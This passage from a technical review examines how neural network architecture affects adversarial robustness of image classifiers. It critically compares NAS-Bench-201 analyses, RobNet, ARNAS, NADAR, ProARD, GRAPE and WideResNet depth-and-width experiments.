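After adversarial training, these networks seem to fall along a single scale of quality. Wu and colleagues also tested them on 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur, snow and compression, at the highest severity. For 14 of the 15, accuracy on the damaged images had a correlation of between 0.918 and 0.989 with accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The exception was altered contrast, at −0.574. But Jung and colleagues found that after standard training, the networks' rankings on different kinds of damage were mostly unrelated.

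A high correlation over the whole space says little about its best networks. Suppose two rankings of n networks are identical except that the top k are in random order. The expected Spearman correlation is then

1 − (k/n)³

Randomly reordering the best 1,000 of the 6,466 networks still leaves a correlation of 0.996. A correlation of 0.985 is compatible with a random order among the best 1,590, almost a quarter of the space. The correlation stays high because the many networks with few convolutions do badly on every measure. Wu and colleagues find that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks and less well near the top.

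For someone choosing a network, the loss in accuracy matters more than the loss in rank, and after adversarial training it was only 0.3 points when local search used clean accuracy as its target. Both measurements were made after adversarial training, so this result does not show that the best networks after standard training are also among the best after adversarial training. The different operations in the two top-ten lists suggest that the overlap is limited. A direct test would look up the robust accuracy, after adversarial training, of the networks that did best after standard training.

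The main reply to Valentim and colleagues is that anyone who needs a robust network will train it adversarially, so architectures should be judged by their performance after that training. Wu and colleagues built their dataset partly for this reason, noting that papers on robust architecture search usually report results for adversarially trained networks. The accuracies support the reply. After standard training, the network from the FGSM search scored 23.18% under APGD at 1/255, while adversarially trained networks in the same space reach 48% under PGD at 8/255. The network that Valentim and colleagues evolved under standard training performed slightly worse than other searched networks after adversarial training.

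The reply settles which measurement to use when choosing a network for practical purposes, but intrinsic robustness may still be meaningful. A researcher who wants to know which connections make a network sensitive may learn more from standard training, where the 408 equal-sized cells differed by a factor of two. Like adversarial training, though, standard training selects weights, so a network's robustness depends on both its weights and its architecture. The two datasets suggest that an architecture's contribution to robustness depends on the training method, in which case adversarial training changes that contribution more than it hides it.

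### A theorem about very wide networks

Wu and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives one reason why the contribution should depend on the training. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one image affects the network's output for another. Let g(x) be the list of derivatives of the output for image x with respect to every weight. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

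If the neural tangent kernel is large for two inputs x and x′, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network but hardly changes in an extremely wide one. In such a wide network, the architecture determines the kernel, and the kernel's value at the random starting weights determines the course of training.

The theorem covers training on a mixture of two losses, with weight 1 − β on clean images and β on attacked ones. Setting β = 0 gives standard training and β = 1 gives pure adversarial training. Each image then contributes a mixed list of derivatives, (1 − β)g(x) + βg(x̂), where x̂ is the attacked version of x. Multiplying two such mixtures gives the joint kernel:

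K_joint = (1 − β)² K_cc + β(1 − β)(K_ca + K_caᵀ) + β² K_aa

K_cc is a table of kernel values for all pairs of clean training images. K_ca pairs clean images with attacked ones, and K_aa pairs attacked images with each other. The theorem says that, with high probability, the expected error on new clean images is at most roughly

L · √(yᵀ K_joint⁻¹ y / N)

plus a term that shrinks as the number of training images N grows. L is the number of layers and y the list of labels, each +1 or −1.

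The expression yᵀK⁻¹y measures how well the kernel fits the labels. Take two images, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. The expression equals 2/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.05 if they have the same label and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if they have opposite labels. The bound is therefore low when the network's derivatives are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. An attack raises the bound if it makes the derivatives for a ship resemble those for a frog.

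The bound for robust error has the same form but a different joint kernel, in which attacked images replace clean ones and images attacked twice replace those attacked once. The second attack starts from the result of the first, so it can exceed the original budget. Under pure adversarial training, only the kernel of twice-attacked images remains, whereas the clean kernel governs the bound for standard training. An architecture can therefore have a favourable kernel for one kind of training and an unfavourable one for the other.

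Measurements on NAS-Bench-201 partly agree with this. Wu and colleagues computed approximate kernel scores for the networks and compared them with accuracy after adversarial training. Scores based on attacked images correlated notably more strongly with accuracy than scores based on clean ones, and the correlation was higher for accuracy at larger budgets. Images attacked with FGSM gave better predictions than images attacked with PGD.

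The theorem does not apply to the networks in the table. It covers fully connected networks with a choice of activation functions and skip connections, and Wu and colleagues extend it to convolutional networks with a choice of filter size. It doesn't cover pooling or cells with several parallel edges. It also assumes two classes, images scaled to the same length, perturbations limited in Euclidean length, and layers far wider than the 16 to 64 channels of NAS-Bench-201. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot fully explain why practical networks work. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a network with a smaller bound may still make more errors.

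### Networks outside the table

The score of 48.2% under PGD is the best among 6,466 networks, which all have fifteen identical cells and the same three widths. It is not a limit for networks in general, since the AdvRush network from the DARTS space scored 52.76% under PGD-20 with the same budget in the retest by Ou and colleagues. That network was trained for 200 passes instead of 50, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the architecture.

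The correlations may not hold in other search spaces either. Cells in NAS-Bench-201 range from a single useful operation to six convolutions, and adding convolutions tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy. In a space where every network is large enough to learn well, other differences between networks would matter more, and the two accuracies could be less closely related. ABanditNAS is an extreme case, with high clean accuracy but very low accuracy under AutoAttack.

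Wu and colleagues say their work is limited by the small number of architectures and the absence of transformers, which are networks built around attention. Neither dataset contains a network whose early cells differ from its late ones, so analyzing them cannot show how much robustness a network loses by repeating a single cell.

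## Searches that let cells differ across the network

A few studies have relaxed the requirement that the network repeat a single cell, either by letting cells differ or by varying the structure around them. Most report more robust networks, but they usually changed several things at once.

### Dense connections in a shared cell

RobNet is the most direct comparison because Guo and colleagues used the same operations with and without a shared cell. They began with a shared cell, using a supernet with a separable convolution and an identity operation on each of the cell's 14 edges, or 28 possible connections. For each batch of training images, they switched off a random selection of connections, ran seven-step PGD against the remaining sub-network, and trained it on the altered images. Because the sub-network changed with every batch, the adversarial examples were not specific to one architecture.

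Guo and colleagues then sampled 1,000 sub-networks and briefly trained each one further. The average robust accuracy under PGD was 50.3%, but many networks scored far lower. To find out which connections mattered, they took the 300 most robust and the 300 least robust networks and fitted a linear classifier, which gives each connection a weight and adds up the weights of those in use. It sorted 98.7% of the 600 networks correctly, and almost all the weights were positive, so nearly every additional connection made a network more likely to be in the robust group. Robust accuracy also had a strong correlation with density:

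D = connections in use / possible connections

The figure of 98.7% overstates how well the classifier works, because it comes from the same networks that Guo and colleagues used to fit the classifier and leaves out the 400 in the middle, which are the hardest to sort. Density is also hard to separate from size. Half of the possible connections are convolutions, so a denser cell usually has more parameters and needs more computation, and either could explain its robustness.

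To limit the effect of size, Guo and colleagues sampled 100 networks in each of three ranges: fewer than 7 convolutions per cell, 8 to 10, and more than 11. In the two lower ranges, networks were more robust when a larger share of their convolutions was on direct edges, which lead from one node to the next. There was no clear relationship in the highest range. Convolutions on consecutive direct edges form a chain, so this result is consistent with Jung and colleagues' finding that stacked convolutions had an advantage after standard training.

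Guo and colleagues used these findings to choose their three shared-cell networks, RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. For each size, they sampled 50 dense networks that favoured direct convolutions, trained each for three more passes, and kept the most robust.

### A different design for every cell

When every cell can have its own design, random sampling covers almost nothing of the space. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for a cheap way to discard poor candidates before training them further. They compared what each cell does to a clean image x and to its attacked version x′. For cell l, with input and output feature maps of height h and width w, they computed

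G_l(x) = (1/hw) · Σ F_in(s, t) F_out(s, t)ᵀ, summed over all positions (s, t)

This table is called the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix. Each entry is large when one input channel and one output channel are active in the same places, so a cell with 64 channels on both sides has 4,096 entries. The distance between the clean and attacked versions, averaged over N images, is

d_l = (1/N) · Σₓ ‖G_l(x) − G_l(x′)‖²

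In 50 sampled networks, a larger distance in the deeper cells went with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

But a small gap doesn't make a network robust. A network with 30% clean and 28% robust accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 85% and 50%, and a cell that always outputs zero has a distance of zero. The measure is therefore better at rejecting fragile networks than at identifying robust ones, and Guo and colleagues used it only for rejection. They sampled 300 cell-free networks, averaged the distance over the last ten cells of each, and dropped those with an average above 0.006. They trained the remaining 68 for three more passes and kept the most robust, which they called RobNet-free. The table compares it with the shared-cell networks on CIFAR-10 after full adversarial training.

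| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-medium | 5.66 million | 78.33% | 49.13% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 million | 78.57% | 49.44% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large, enlarged | 33.42 million | 85.69% | 50.53% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 million | 82.79% | 52.74% | 52.57% |

Under 100-step PGD, RobNet-free beat RobNet-large by 3.3 points with 20% fewer parameters. It also beat RobNet-medium, which is closer to it in size, by 3.6 points, and the enlarged network, which has six times as many parameters, by 2.3 points. Its lead over RobNet-large on other datasets was 4.3 points for SVHN, 1.0 for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.7 for CIFAR-100.

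Separate cell designs are only one possible reason for RobNet-free's lead. RobNet-large was the best of 50 candidates that met a density rule, while RobNet-free was the best of 68 that passed the FSP filter. Guo and colleagues did not apply the FSP filter to shared-cell networks, so the filter alone might have produced the gain. They also don't report how much computation the networks need, and they present only one network of each kind, described as representative rather than the best.

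In the common retest on CIFAR-10, Ou and colleagues measured 48.56% robust accuracy for RobNet-free under AutoAttack. P-DARTS, which repeats its cells and came from a search for clean accuracy, scored 48.52%, a difference of four test images. Under 100-step PGD, the two scored 51.14% and 50.91%. Letting cells differ brought no visible advantage here, even though RobNet-free has 5.6 million parameters to P-DARTS's 3.4 million and needs 45% more computation. Ou and colleagues did not retest RobNet-large, so it is unclear whether its 3.3-point deficit would persist under AutoAttack.

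### Separate early and late cells

ARNAS, the search method of Ou and colleagues, adds far less freedom. It adds only a second normal cell design, for the part of the network after the second reduction cell. They call the early design the accurate cell and the late one the robust cell. Both can use the same operations, and the names describe what the searches tended to find. They got the idea from studies that varied depth and width by hand at different stages of the network.

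The search tries to lower the clean and adversarial losses together. Many earlier methods add the two losses with a fixed weight, and a step that lowers the sum can raise one of them. ARNAS instead uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm. Let g₁ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the architecture weights α, and g₂ the gradient of the adversarial loss multiplied by a coefficient of 0.1. At each step the program finds

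γ* = the γ between 0 and 1 that minimises ‖γg₁ + (1 − γ)g₂‖²

and moves α in the direction opposite to that mixture.

Suppose there are only two α values, and the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1). A small step against this sum lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, because the sum's product with g₂ is −1. The algorithm instead sets γ* = 5/17, which gives the mixture (3/17, 12/17). Its product with either gradient is 9/17, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest mixture is zero and the architecture weights do not change, because no small step can lower both losses.

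Researchers using the method must still choose a weight, because the coefficient of 0.1 affects the balance. In the example, the clean loss and one tenth of the adversarial loss fall at the same rate, so the adversarial loss itself falls ten times as fast as the clean loss. In the ARNAS space, replacing a fixed sum with this algorithm raised clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.92%, and Ou and colleagues report that robust accuracy also improved.

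The final ARNAS network had 52.66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than AdvRush, with similar clean accuracy. The two networks are also similar in size, with 4.5 million and 4.2 million parameters. But ARNAS needs 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 669 million for AdvRush and 551 million for P-DARTS.

Most of the additional computation comes from the channel widths. In a typical convolution, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of channels, and the computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of positions in the feature map. Each halving of height and width leaves a quarter of the positions. If the three groups of cells have c, 2c and 4c channels and are otherwise alike, then

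parameters ∝ (1 + 4 + 16)c² = 21c², computation ∝ (1 + 4/4 + 16/16)c² = 3c²

With widths of c, 2c and 2c, as in ARNAS, the totals are

parameters ∝ (1 + 4 + 4)c² = 9c², computation ∝ (1 + 4/4 + 4/16)c² = 2.25c²

The ARNAS network needs about 1.53 times as many initial channels to reach the same number of parameters, and at that width it needs 1.75 times as much computation. Adding cells evenly or widening every layer cannot remove this difference, because both changes multiply parameters and computation by about the same factor. Two networks with the same cell operations but different width ratios can match in parameters or in computation, but not in both.

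### Widths and cell designs in the ARNAS ablation

Ou and colleagues tested six versions of their search space on CIFAR-10. Each version uses either one or two designs for the normal cells across the three groups.

| Normal cells | Widths | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design throughout | 1 : 2 : 4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| Separate design in the last group | 1 : 2 : 4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
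| Separate design in the last group | 1 : 2 : 3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| Separate design in the last group | 1 : 2 : 2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| Separate design in the first group | 1 : 2 : 2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| Separate design in the middle group | 1 : 2 : 2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |

At the usual widths, a separate design for the late cells raised robust accuracy by 0.54 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Narrowing the last group from 4 to 2 then added 3.51 points of robust accuracy and 2.93 of clean accuracy, so about 87% of the total gain in robust accuracy came with the change in widths. Ou and colleagues report total gains of 2.23 points in clean accuracy and 2.78 in robust accuracy in their text, but their table shows gains of 2.76 and 4.05. They conclude that different structures in different positions make a network both accurate and robust, which overstates the cells' contribution,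 given the results in the table.

The table lacks the most useful comparison, a single design with widths of 1 : 2 : 2. If that network scored about 55%, separate cells would add very little. If it scored about 52%, the new widths would help only in combination with separate cells. The table also doesn't list parameters or computation, so the gain from the new widths may just come from more computation.

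The results may also be noisy. The last three versions in the table have equally large search spaces and the same widths, and differ only in which group has its own design, yet their robust accuracies range from 50.74% to 55.87%. Either it matters a great deal which group has a separate design, or search results can vary by several points from one run to the next. If they vary that much, the 0.54-point difference is not evidence about separate cells, and even the 3.51-point difference could be partly luck.

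Ou and colleagues also argue that the late cells contain dilated convolutions because these have fewer trainable weights than separable convolutions, so a perturbation has less effect on the output. They did not test this explanation by replacing the dilated convolutions in a finished network and retraining it.

It is also unclear which search found the cells. Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, had already published the same CIFAR-10 results and the same six-row ablation, to the second decimal place, for a search called DSARA. DSARA used only the adversarial loss for 20 passes, then both losses for another 10, with a budget of 2/255. The search described in the 2024 paper used both losses for 50 passes, with a budget of 8/255. Two different searches are very unlikely to produce identical results. Ou and colleagues also wrote in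 2022 that using both losses from the start led to poor test results, but the 2024 paper describes a search that does this.

### Transfer to other datasets

Ou and colleagues trained the network on three other datasets without searching again. They present the Tiny-ImageNet result as evidence that searched architectures can transfer to harder tasks. In 2022 they had reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset.

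| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (both papers) | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% |
| P-DARTS (2022) | 42.35% | 19.74% | 17.27% |
| DSARA (2022) | 40.62% | 18.99% | 17.61% |
| P-DARTS (2024) | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| ARNAS (2024) | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% |

ARNAS has the highest clean accuracy and by far the highest accuracy under FGSM, but under PGD-20 it does worse than P-DARTS and WideResNet, a hand-designed residual network with more channels than usual. ARNAS's accuracy drops 28.5 points from FGSM to PGD-20, compared with 6.6 on CIFAR-10. Such a large drop is a sign of gradient masking, so a stronger attack might lower its accuracy below 21.49%.

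The SVHN result is doubtful as well. Ou and colleagues report 95.84% clean accuracy for ARNAS and 92.02% under PGD-20, which would mean that the attack hardly works. RobNet-free scored 55.59% under 100-step PGD at the same budget. Even ResNet-18 scored 69.51% in Ou and colleagues' tests but 46.08% in Guo and colleagues', a larger gap than 80 additional attack steps usually cause. The CIFAR-100 result is more believable. ARNAS scored 29.54% under PGD-20, compared with 25.83% for P-DARTS, and only three points higher under FGSM. Ou and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for any of these datasets.

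### Extra cells beside a fixed backbone

Another way to go beyond a stack of identical cells is to add a searched part to an existing network. *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced NADAR, which starts from a WideResNet with 46.2 million parameters, places searched cells alongside each of its three blocks, and combines the cells' outputs with those of the backbone. "Dilation" here means enlarging the network, not using dilated convolutions. NADAR changes the outer structure, but all the added cells share one design.

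During the search, the backbone trains on clean images and the added cells on adversarial ones. The added cells must not make the network worse on clean images:

L_clean(backbone with added cells) − L_clean(backbone) ≤ 0

Whenever the left side is positive, the program increases a penalty in proportion to the violation. It can also multiply the adversarial loss by a term that grows with computation, which favours cells that need less computation. The search uses three cells per block, and the final network uses six. Li and colleagues then trained the final network with seven-step PGD.

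The larger of their two designs adds 4.4 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the backbone has. It raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 45.84% to 53.43% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.25% to 86.23%. Robust accuracy rose from 44.28% to 50.45% under the strongest single attack in AutoAttack, so the gain is not limited to PGD.

Unlike most searches for robust networks, this one has a random control. Li and colleagues added five randomly designed cells to the same backbone and trained the resulting networks in the same way. The random networks' median robust accuracy was about the same as that of the plain backbone, and both searched designs beat all five, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the result. The search objective also mattered. When they trained the whole network on adversarial images during the search, the final network scored 45.97% under PGD-20, no better than the backbone.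 Training the backbone on clean images instead raised this to 48.53%, and adding the constraint raised it to 53.18%.

The size of the gain is uncertain, however. In a test of how many cells to add, networks with three, six and nine cells per block scored 47.78%, 49.63% and 45.25%. The six-cell network has the same number of added parameters as the one that scored 53.43% in the main comparison, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference of 3.8 points. The gain over the backbone is either 3.8 or 7.6 points, depending on which score is used. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 backbone and PGD training, the gain was only 0.5 points, and training took 2.4 times as long.

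Li and colleagues also present a theorem that is meant to bound the adversarial error of the enlarged network. For two classes labelled y = +1 and −1, with h_b(x) as the backbone's score and h_d(x) as the change due to the added cells, it states that

adversarial error ≤ clean error of the backbone + E[max over x′ of e^(−y·h_b(x)) · (e^(−h_b(x)·h_b(x′)) · e^(−y·h_d(x′)) − 1)]

A simple example contradicts it. Suppose every image has the label +1, the backbone scores every clean image +1, and an attacker can always lower the score to −1. If the added cells do nothing, the clean error is 0 and the adversarial error is 1, but the right-hand side is e⁻¹ · (e − 1) ≈ 0.63. The support for NADAR therefore comes from its experiments.

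The complete NADAR network has 50.6 million parameters and needs about 7.4 billion operations, so it is eleven times as large as ARNAS and needs almost six times as much computation. Ou and colleagues list it in their comparison with 4.4 million parameters and 700 million operations, which is close to the size of the other searched networks, but those figures cover only the added cells. The accuracies they report for NADAR on clean images and under FGSM and PGD are identical to those that Li and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from a new training run.

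### Fixed blocks of varying depth and width

The ARNAS ablation suggests that the outer structure may matter more than the cells. Two newer methods keep a standard block and change only the number of blocks or their width.

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, trained a supernet whose sub-networks differ in the number of blocks per stage, the output width of each block, and its expansion, which sets the number of channels inside the block. With two to four blocks per stage, three widths and three expansions per block, and five stages, there are

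(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

possible networks. The count is about as high as for the DARTS space, but the networks differ in ways that a repeated cell rules out.

The supernet's weights have to work for all of these networks without retraining. Mousavi and colleagues first trained the largest network adversarially for 300 passes, then used it as the teacher for the smaller ones, or students, through distillation. Each student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities for a clean image when given either that image or its attacked version. Sampling students of every kind from the start worked badly. Training went better in three steps of 120 passes each, with students that varied first only in width, then also in depth, and finally in expansion too. The best students from this procedure were up to 14 points more robust than the best from random sampling.

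To search the supernet, Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracy of 2,000 sub-networks and trained a small network to predict it for the rest. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the best candidates within a limit on computation. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20. They based their supernets on two existing networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3.

| Dataset and design | TRADES training | Distillation from a WideResNet | ProARD |
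|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3 | 48.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV3 | 27.2% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, ProARD leads by 1.6 points with the ResNet design and by 0.4 with the MobileNet design. On CIFAR-100, both ProARD networks score lower than the fixed network trained by distillation. The ProARD networks also have more parameters than the fixed ones and were trained with a different teacher and schedule, so even the CIFAR-10 gains can't be attributed to the search. Mousavi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

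ProARD is better evidence that a search with variable depth and width is computationally feasible under adversarial training. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that producing networks for 50 kinds of device this way takes a sixtieth of the computation needed to distil each network separately. If so, training the whole supernet, with its 660 passes, took less computation than distilling one network separately. That seems too low, unless the estimate for separate training includes training a new teacher each time. But even a much smaller saving would make the method practical.

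*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture during training. Each of the eight residual blocks in its ResNet-18 starts at a quarter of its normal internal width, and at regular intervals the program makes one block about 15% wider. The new channels have no effect at first because their outgoing weights start at zero. Ten enlargements bring a block to its normal width, and more can take it beyond that.

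To decide which block to enlarge, the program collects each block's outputs for a batch of adversarial examples and measures how many independent directions they use. It divides the singular values of the outputs, which give the amount of variation in each direction, by their total to get shares pᵢ, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), score = effective rank / internal width

If the variation is spread evenly over 32 directions, the effective rank is 32, so a block with 64 internal channels scores 0.5 and a block with 128 scores 0.25. The search enlarges the block with the highest score.

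In the final comparison, "smoothing" means a term added to the training loss that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. It does not affect the architecture.

| Training | Final widths | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | normal | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | uneven | 53.28% |
| Smoothing | normal | 56.05% |
| Smoothing and growth in a fixed order | normal | 56.52% |
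| Smoothing and guided growth | uneven | 56.94% |

Smoothing accounts for 4.35 points of the 5.24-point gain, without any change to the architecture. Growing the blocks in a fixed order adds 0.47 points. The final network is an ordinary ResNet-18, so this gain comes from how it was trained. Guided growth adds another 0.42 points, or 42 test images. Ye and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20, so neither of these smaller gains is secure.

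The guided network needs almost the same computation as ResNet-18 but has 21% fewer parameters. This implies that it has relatively more channels in its early blocks, where each weight is used in more computations, and fewer in its late ones. ARNAS shifts width in the same direction. Ye and colleagues don't report training a network with those widths from the start, with smoothing but without growth, which would test whether the uneven widths help by themselves.

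### Requirements for a fair test

None of these studies isolates the effect of letting cells differ. Ou and colleagues came closest with their comparison at widths of 1 : 2 : 4. A convincing test could extend it to four versions of the search space, combining either one or two normal cell designs with widths of either 1 : 2 : 4 or 1 : 2 : 2. Their table already includes three of these versions.

The networks in such a test should have equal numbers of parameters and need equal computation. If their widths are the same, small changes to the number of channels should bring both close enough. Otherwise, researchers would need two comparisons, one at equal parameter counts and one at equal computation. A gain that appeared only at equal parameter counts, as in ARNAS, could come from the difference in computation.

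The final networks also need to be trained for the same number of passes, against the same attack, and with the same tuning effort. The searches need the same strategy and number of candidates, unlike the searches for RobNet-large and RobNet-free. The final evaluation should use AutoAttack on every dataset, since the results of ARNAS on Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN show how little can be concluded from FGSM and even PGD-20.

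Repeated searches would show how much of a difference between versions is due to chance. Suppose the final network's robust accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across searches. With ten searches per version, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45 points. A gain of 3.5 points would then be unmistakable, but a gain of 0.54 points would need about 28 searches per version to equal two standard errors.

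The computation is feasible. Liu and Jin give 80 hours for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so training ten final networks for each of the four versions would take 3,200 hours, plus the time for the searches. Wu and colleagues used more than 30 times as many GPU hours for their table of NAS-Bench-201.

Researchers should also train networks drawn at random from each version of the space, to separate the effect of the space from that of the search strategy. If the random networks from the larger space were more robust on average but the searched ones were not, the search strategy would be the problem. If neither group improved, separate cell designs would probably do little for robustness at that size.

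## Controlled experiments on depth, width and block design

Some researchers study robust architectures without using automated search. They change one feature of a standard network, train every version adversarially with the same settings, and compare the results. Three groups did this with residual networks. Many of the features they varied, such as the depth and width of each part of the network, belong to the outer structure that a cell-based search fixes in advance.

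Two of the groups started from WideResNet (WRN), which processes CIFAR-10 images in three stages. Each stage is a series of residual blocks that work at the same resolution, which is 32×32 positions in the first stage, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers, with five blocks per stage and two 3×3 convolutions per block. Its widening factor of 10 gives the stages 160, 320 and 640 channels instead of 16, 32 and 64.

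### A smaller last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each stage of WRN-34-10 one, three, five, seven or nine blocks. They adversarially trained all 125 combinations and tested them with PGD-20. Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and networks of about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points in robust accuracy.

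The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and reached about 54% robust accuracy with half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. However, it needs about 14% more operations per image because its additional early blocks process larger feature maps.

Narrowing the last stage gives clearer evidence, because it reduces both parameters and computation. When Huang, Wang and colleagues cut the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4, the network shrank from 46 to 17 million parameters and needed 28% fewer operations, but its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from about 52% to 55%. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robustness. In the last stage, a factor of 2 was worse than 4, and removing the stage altogether left the network 2 points below the standard one.

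They then multiplied all three widening factors of the narrowed network by the same number. Doubling the factors quadrupled the parameters to 68 million but raised robust accuracy by only 0.36 points, to 55.35%. Halving them reduced the parameters to 4.3 million and robust accuracy to 54.07%. That is still about one point higher than the 53.09% of WRN-34-12, a uniformly widened network with 66 million parameters.

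The same change also helped other kinds of network. Huang, Wang and colleagues took a network of 11 DARTS cells and reduced the last stage from 288 to 116 channels, without altering the cells. This removed 62% of the parameters and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.23% to 55.01%. Under GAMA, a stronger attack with 100 steps, the gain was only 0.2 points. The AutoAttack figures for the modified DARTS network are identical to those for a modified DenseNet and were probably copied by mistake, so they can't show whether the change improved robustness.

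### Moving width forward at a fixed parameter count

The doubled network, called WRN-34-R, has almost as many parameters as WRN-34-12 but distributes them differently. Each 3×3 convolution has 9 × input channels × output channels weights. A weight in the first stage is used in 1,024 multiplications per image, one for each position, and a weight in the last stage in 64, so moving a weight from the last stage to the first multiplies its computation by 16. The table gives totals for all the convolutions in each stage, with operations in billions.

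| Stage | WRN-34-12: channels | Parameters | Operations | WRN-34-R: channels | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 192 | 3.0 million | 3.1 | 320 | 8.3 million | 8.5 |
| Second | 384 | 12.7 million | 3.2 | 640 | 35.2 million | 9.0 |
| Last | 768 | 50.7 million | 3.2 | 512 | 24.5 million | 1.6 |
| Total | | 66.4 million | 9.6 | | 68.1 million | 19.1 |

The parameter count rises by 2.5% while the computation doubles, so a comparison at equal parameter counts favours the network with wide early stages. This favoured ARNAS, whose channel ratio of 1 : 2 : 2 is close to the 1 : 2 : 1.6 of WRN-34-R.

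Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, retrained both networks three times with TRADES. (The two papers have different lead authors, Hanxun Huang and Shihua Huang.) Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R averaged 53.23%, 1.26 points more than WRN-34-12 at 51.97%. They also trained WRN-46-14, a uniformly widened network that needs 18.6 billion operations, nearly as many as WRN-34-R. It scored 52.63%, so WRN-34-R led by only 0.60 points at similar computation. On CIFAR-100, WRN-34-R led WRN-34-12 by 0.84 points and WRN-46-14 by only 0.03.

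Much of WRN-34-R's advantage may therefore come from extra computation, but this doesn't overturn the basic finding. Before doubling, the narrowed network needs only 4.8 billion operations, half as many as WRN-34-12, yet it scored 1.9 points higher under PGD-20. Comparing those two networks under AutoAttack would be a better test.

When training stops also affects AutoAttack accuracy more than this change of widths does. After ordinary adversarial training, WRN-34-12 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.18% at its best checkpoint and 46.06% at its last. The new widths added 0.85 points at the best checkpoint and 0.69 at the last.

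### A partial explanation

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result with the Lipschitz constant, which RACL also tries to keep small. They prove that for a network with n layers and random, normally distributed weights, the expected constant is at most

∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by another factor, and wider layers have larger factors. Narrower and shallower networks should therefore change their outputs less when an image changes. The bound says nothing about whether they can still learn the task, so the best design has to balance stability against capacity.

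The theorem doesn't explain why the last stage is the one to shrink, because narrowing any stage to 40% of its width multiplies the factors of the layers inside it by √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The effect of width also depends on holding σ constant. If σ scales as 1/√h, as in common weight initialization schemes, the width cancels out.

To check the explanation, Huang, Wang and colleagues measured how far PGD-20 could move the outputs of trained networks relative to the size of the perturbation. By this measure, narrowing the last stage made the whole network more stable. Narrowing the first stage stabilised that stage but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage also stabilised the whole network, but clean and robust accuracy fell. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, which fits the measurements, though they made the suggestion after seeing them.

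### Balancing depth against width

Huang, Lu and colleagues covered more designs, adversarially training over 1,200 networks in total. Trying seven depths for each stage gave 343 networks, and trying eight widths gave another 512. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robustness. The most robust networks again had small last stages. Averaging the best designs gave a depth ratio of 2 : 2 : 1 and a widening-factor ratio of 2 : 2.5 : 1, or 1 : 2.5 : 2 in channels.

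They then held computation constant and traded depth for width, measuring the balance by

r = total blocks / (total blocks + total of the widening factors)

Robust accuracy rose until r was about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The smallest proposed design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r = 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. WRN-28-10, which needs about the same computation, has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so r ≈ 0.29. The recommended network is therefore much deeper and narrower than usual. The value 0.7 has no meaning outside this family, since it would change if researchers counted layers instead of blocks or channels instead of widening factors.

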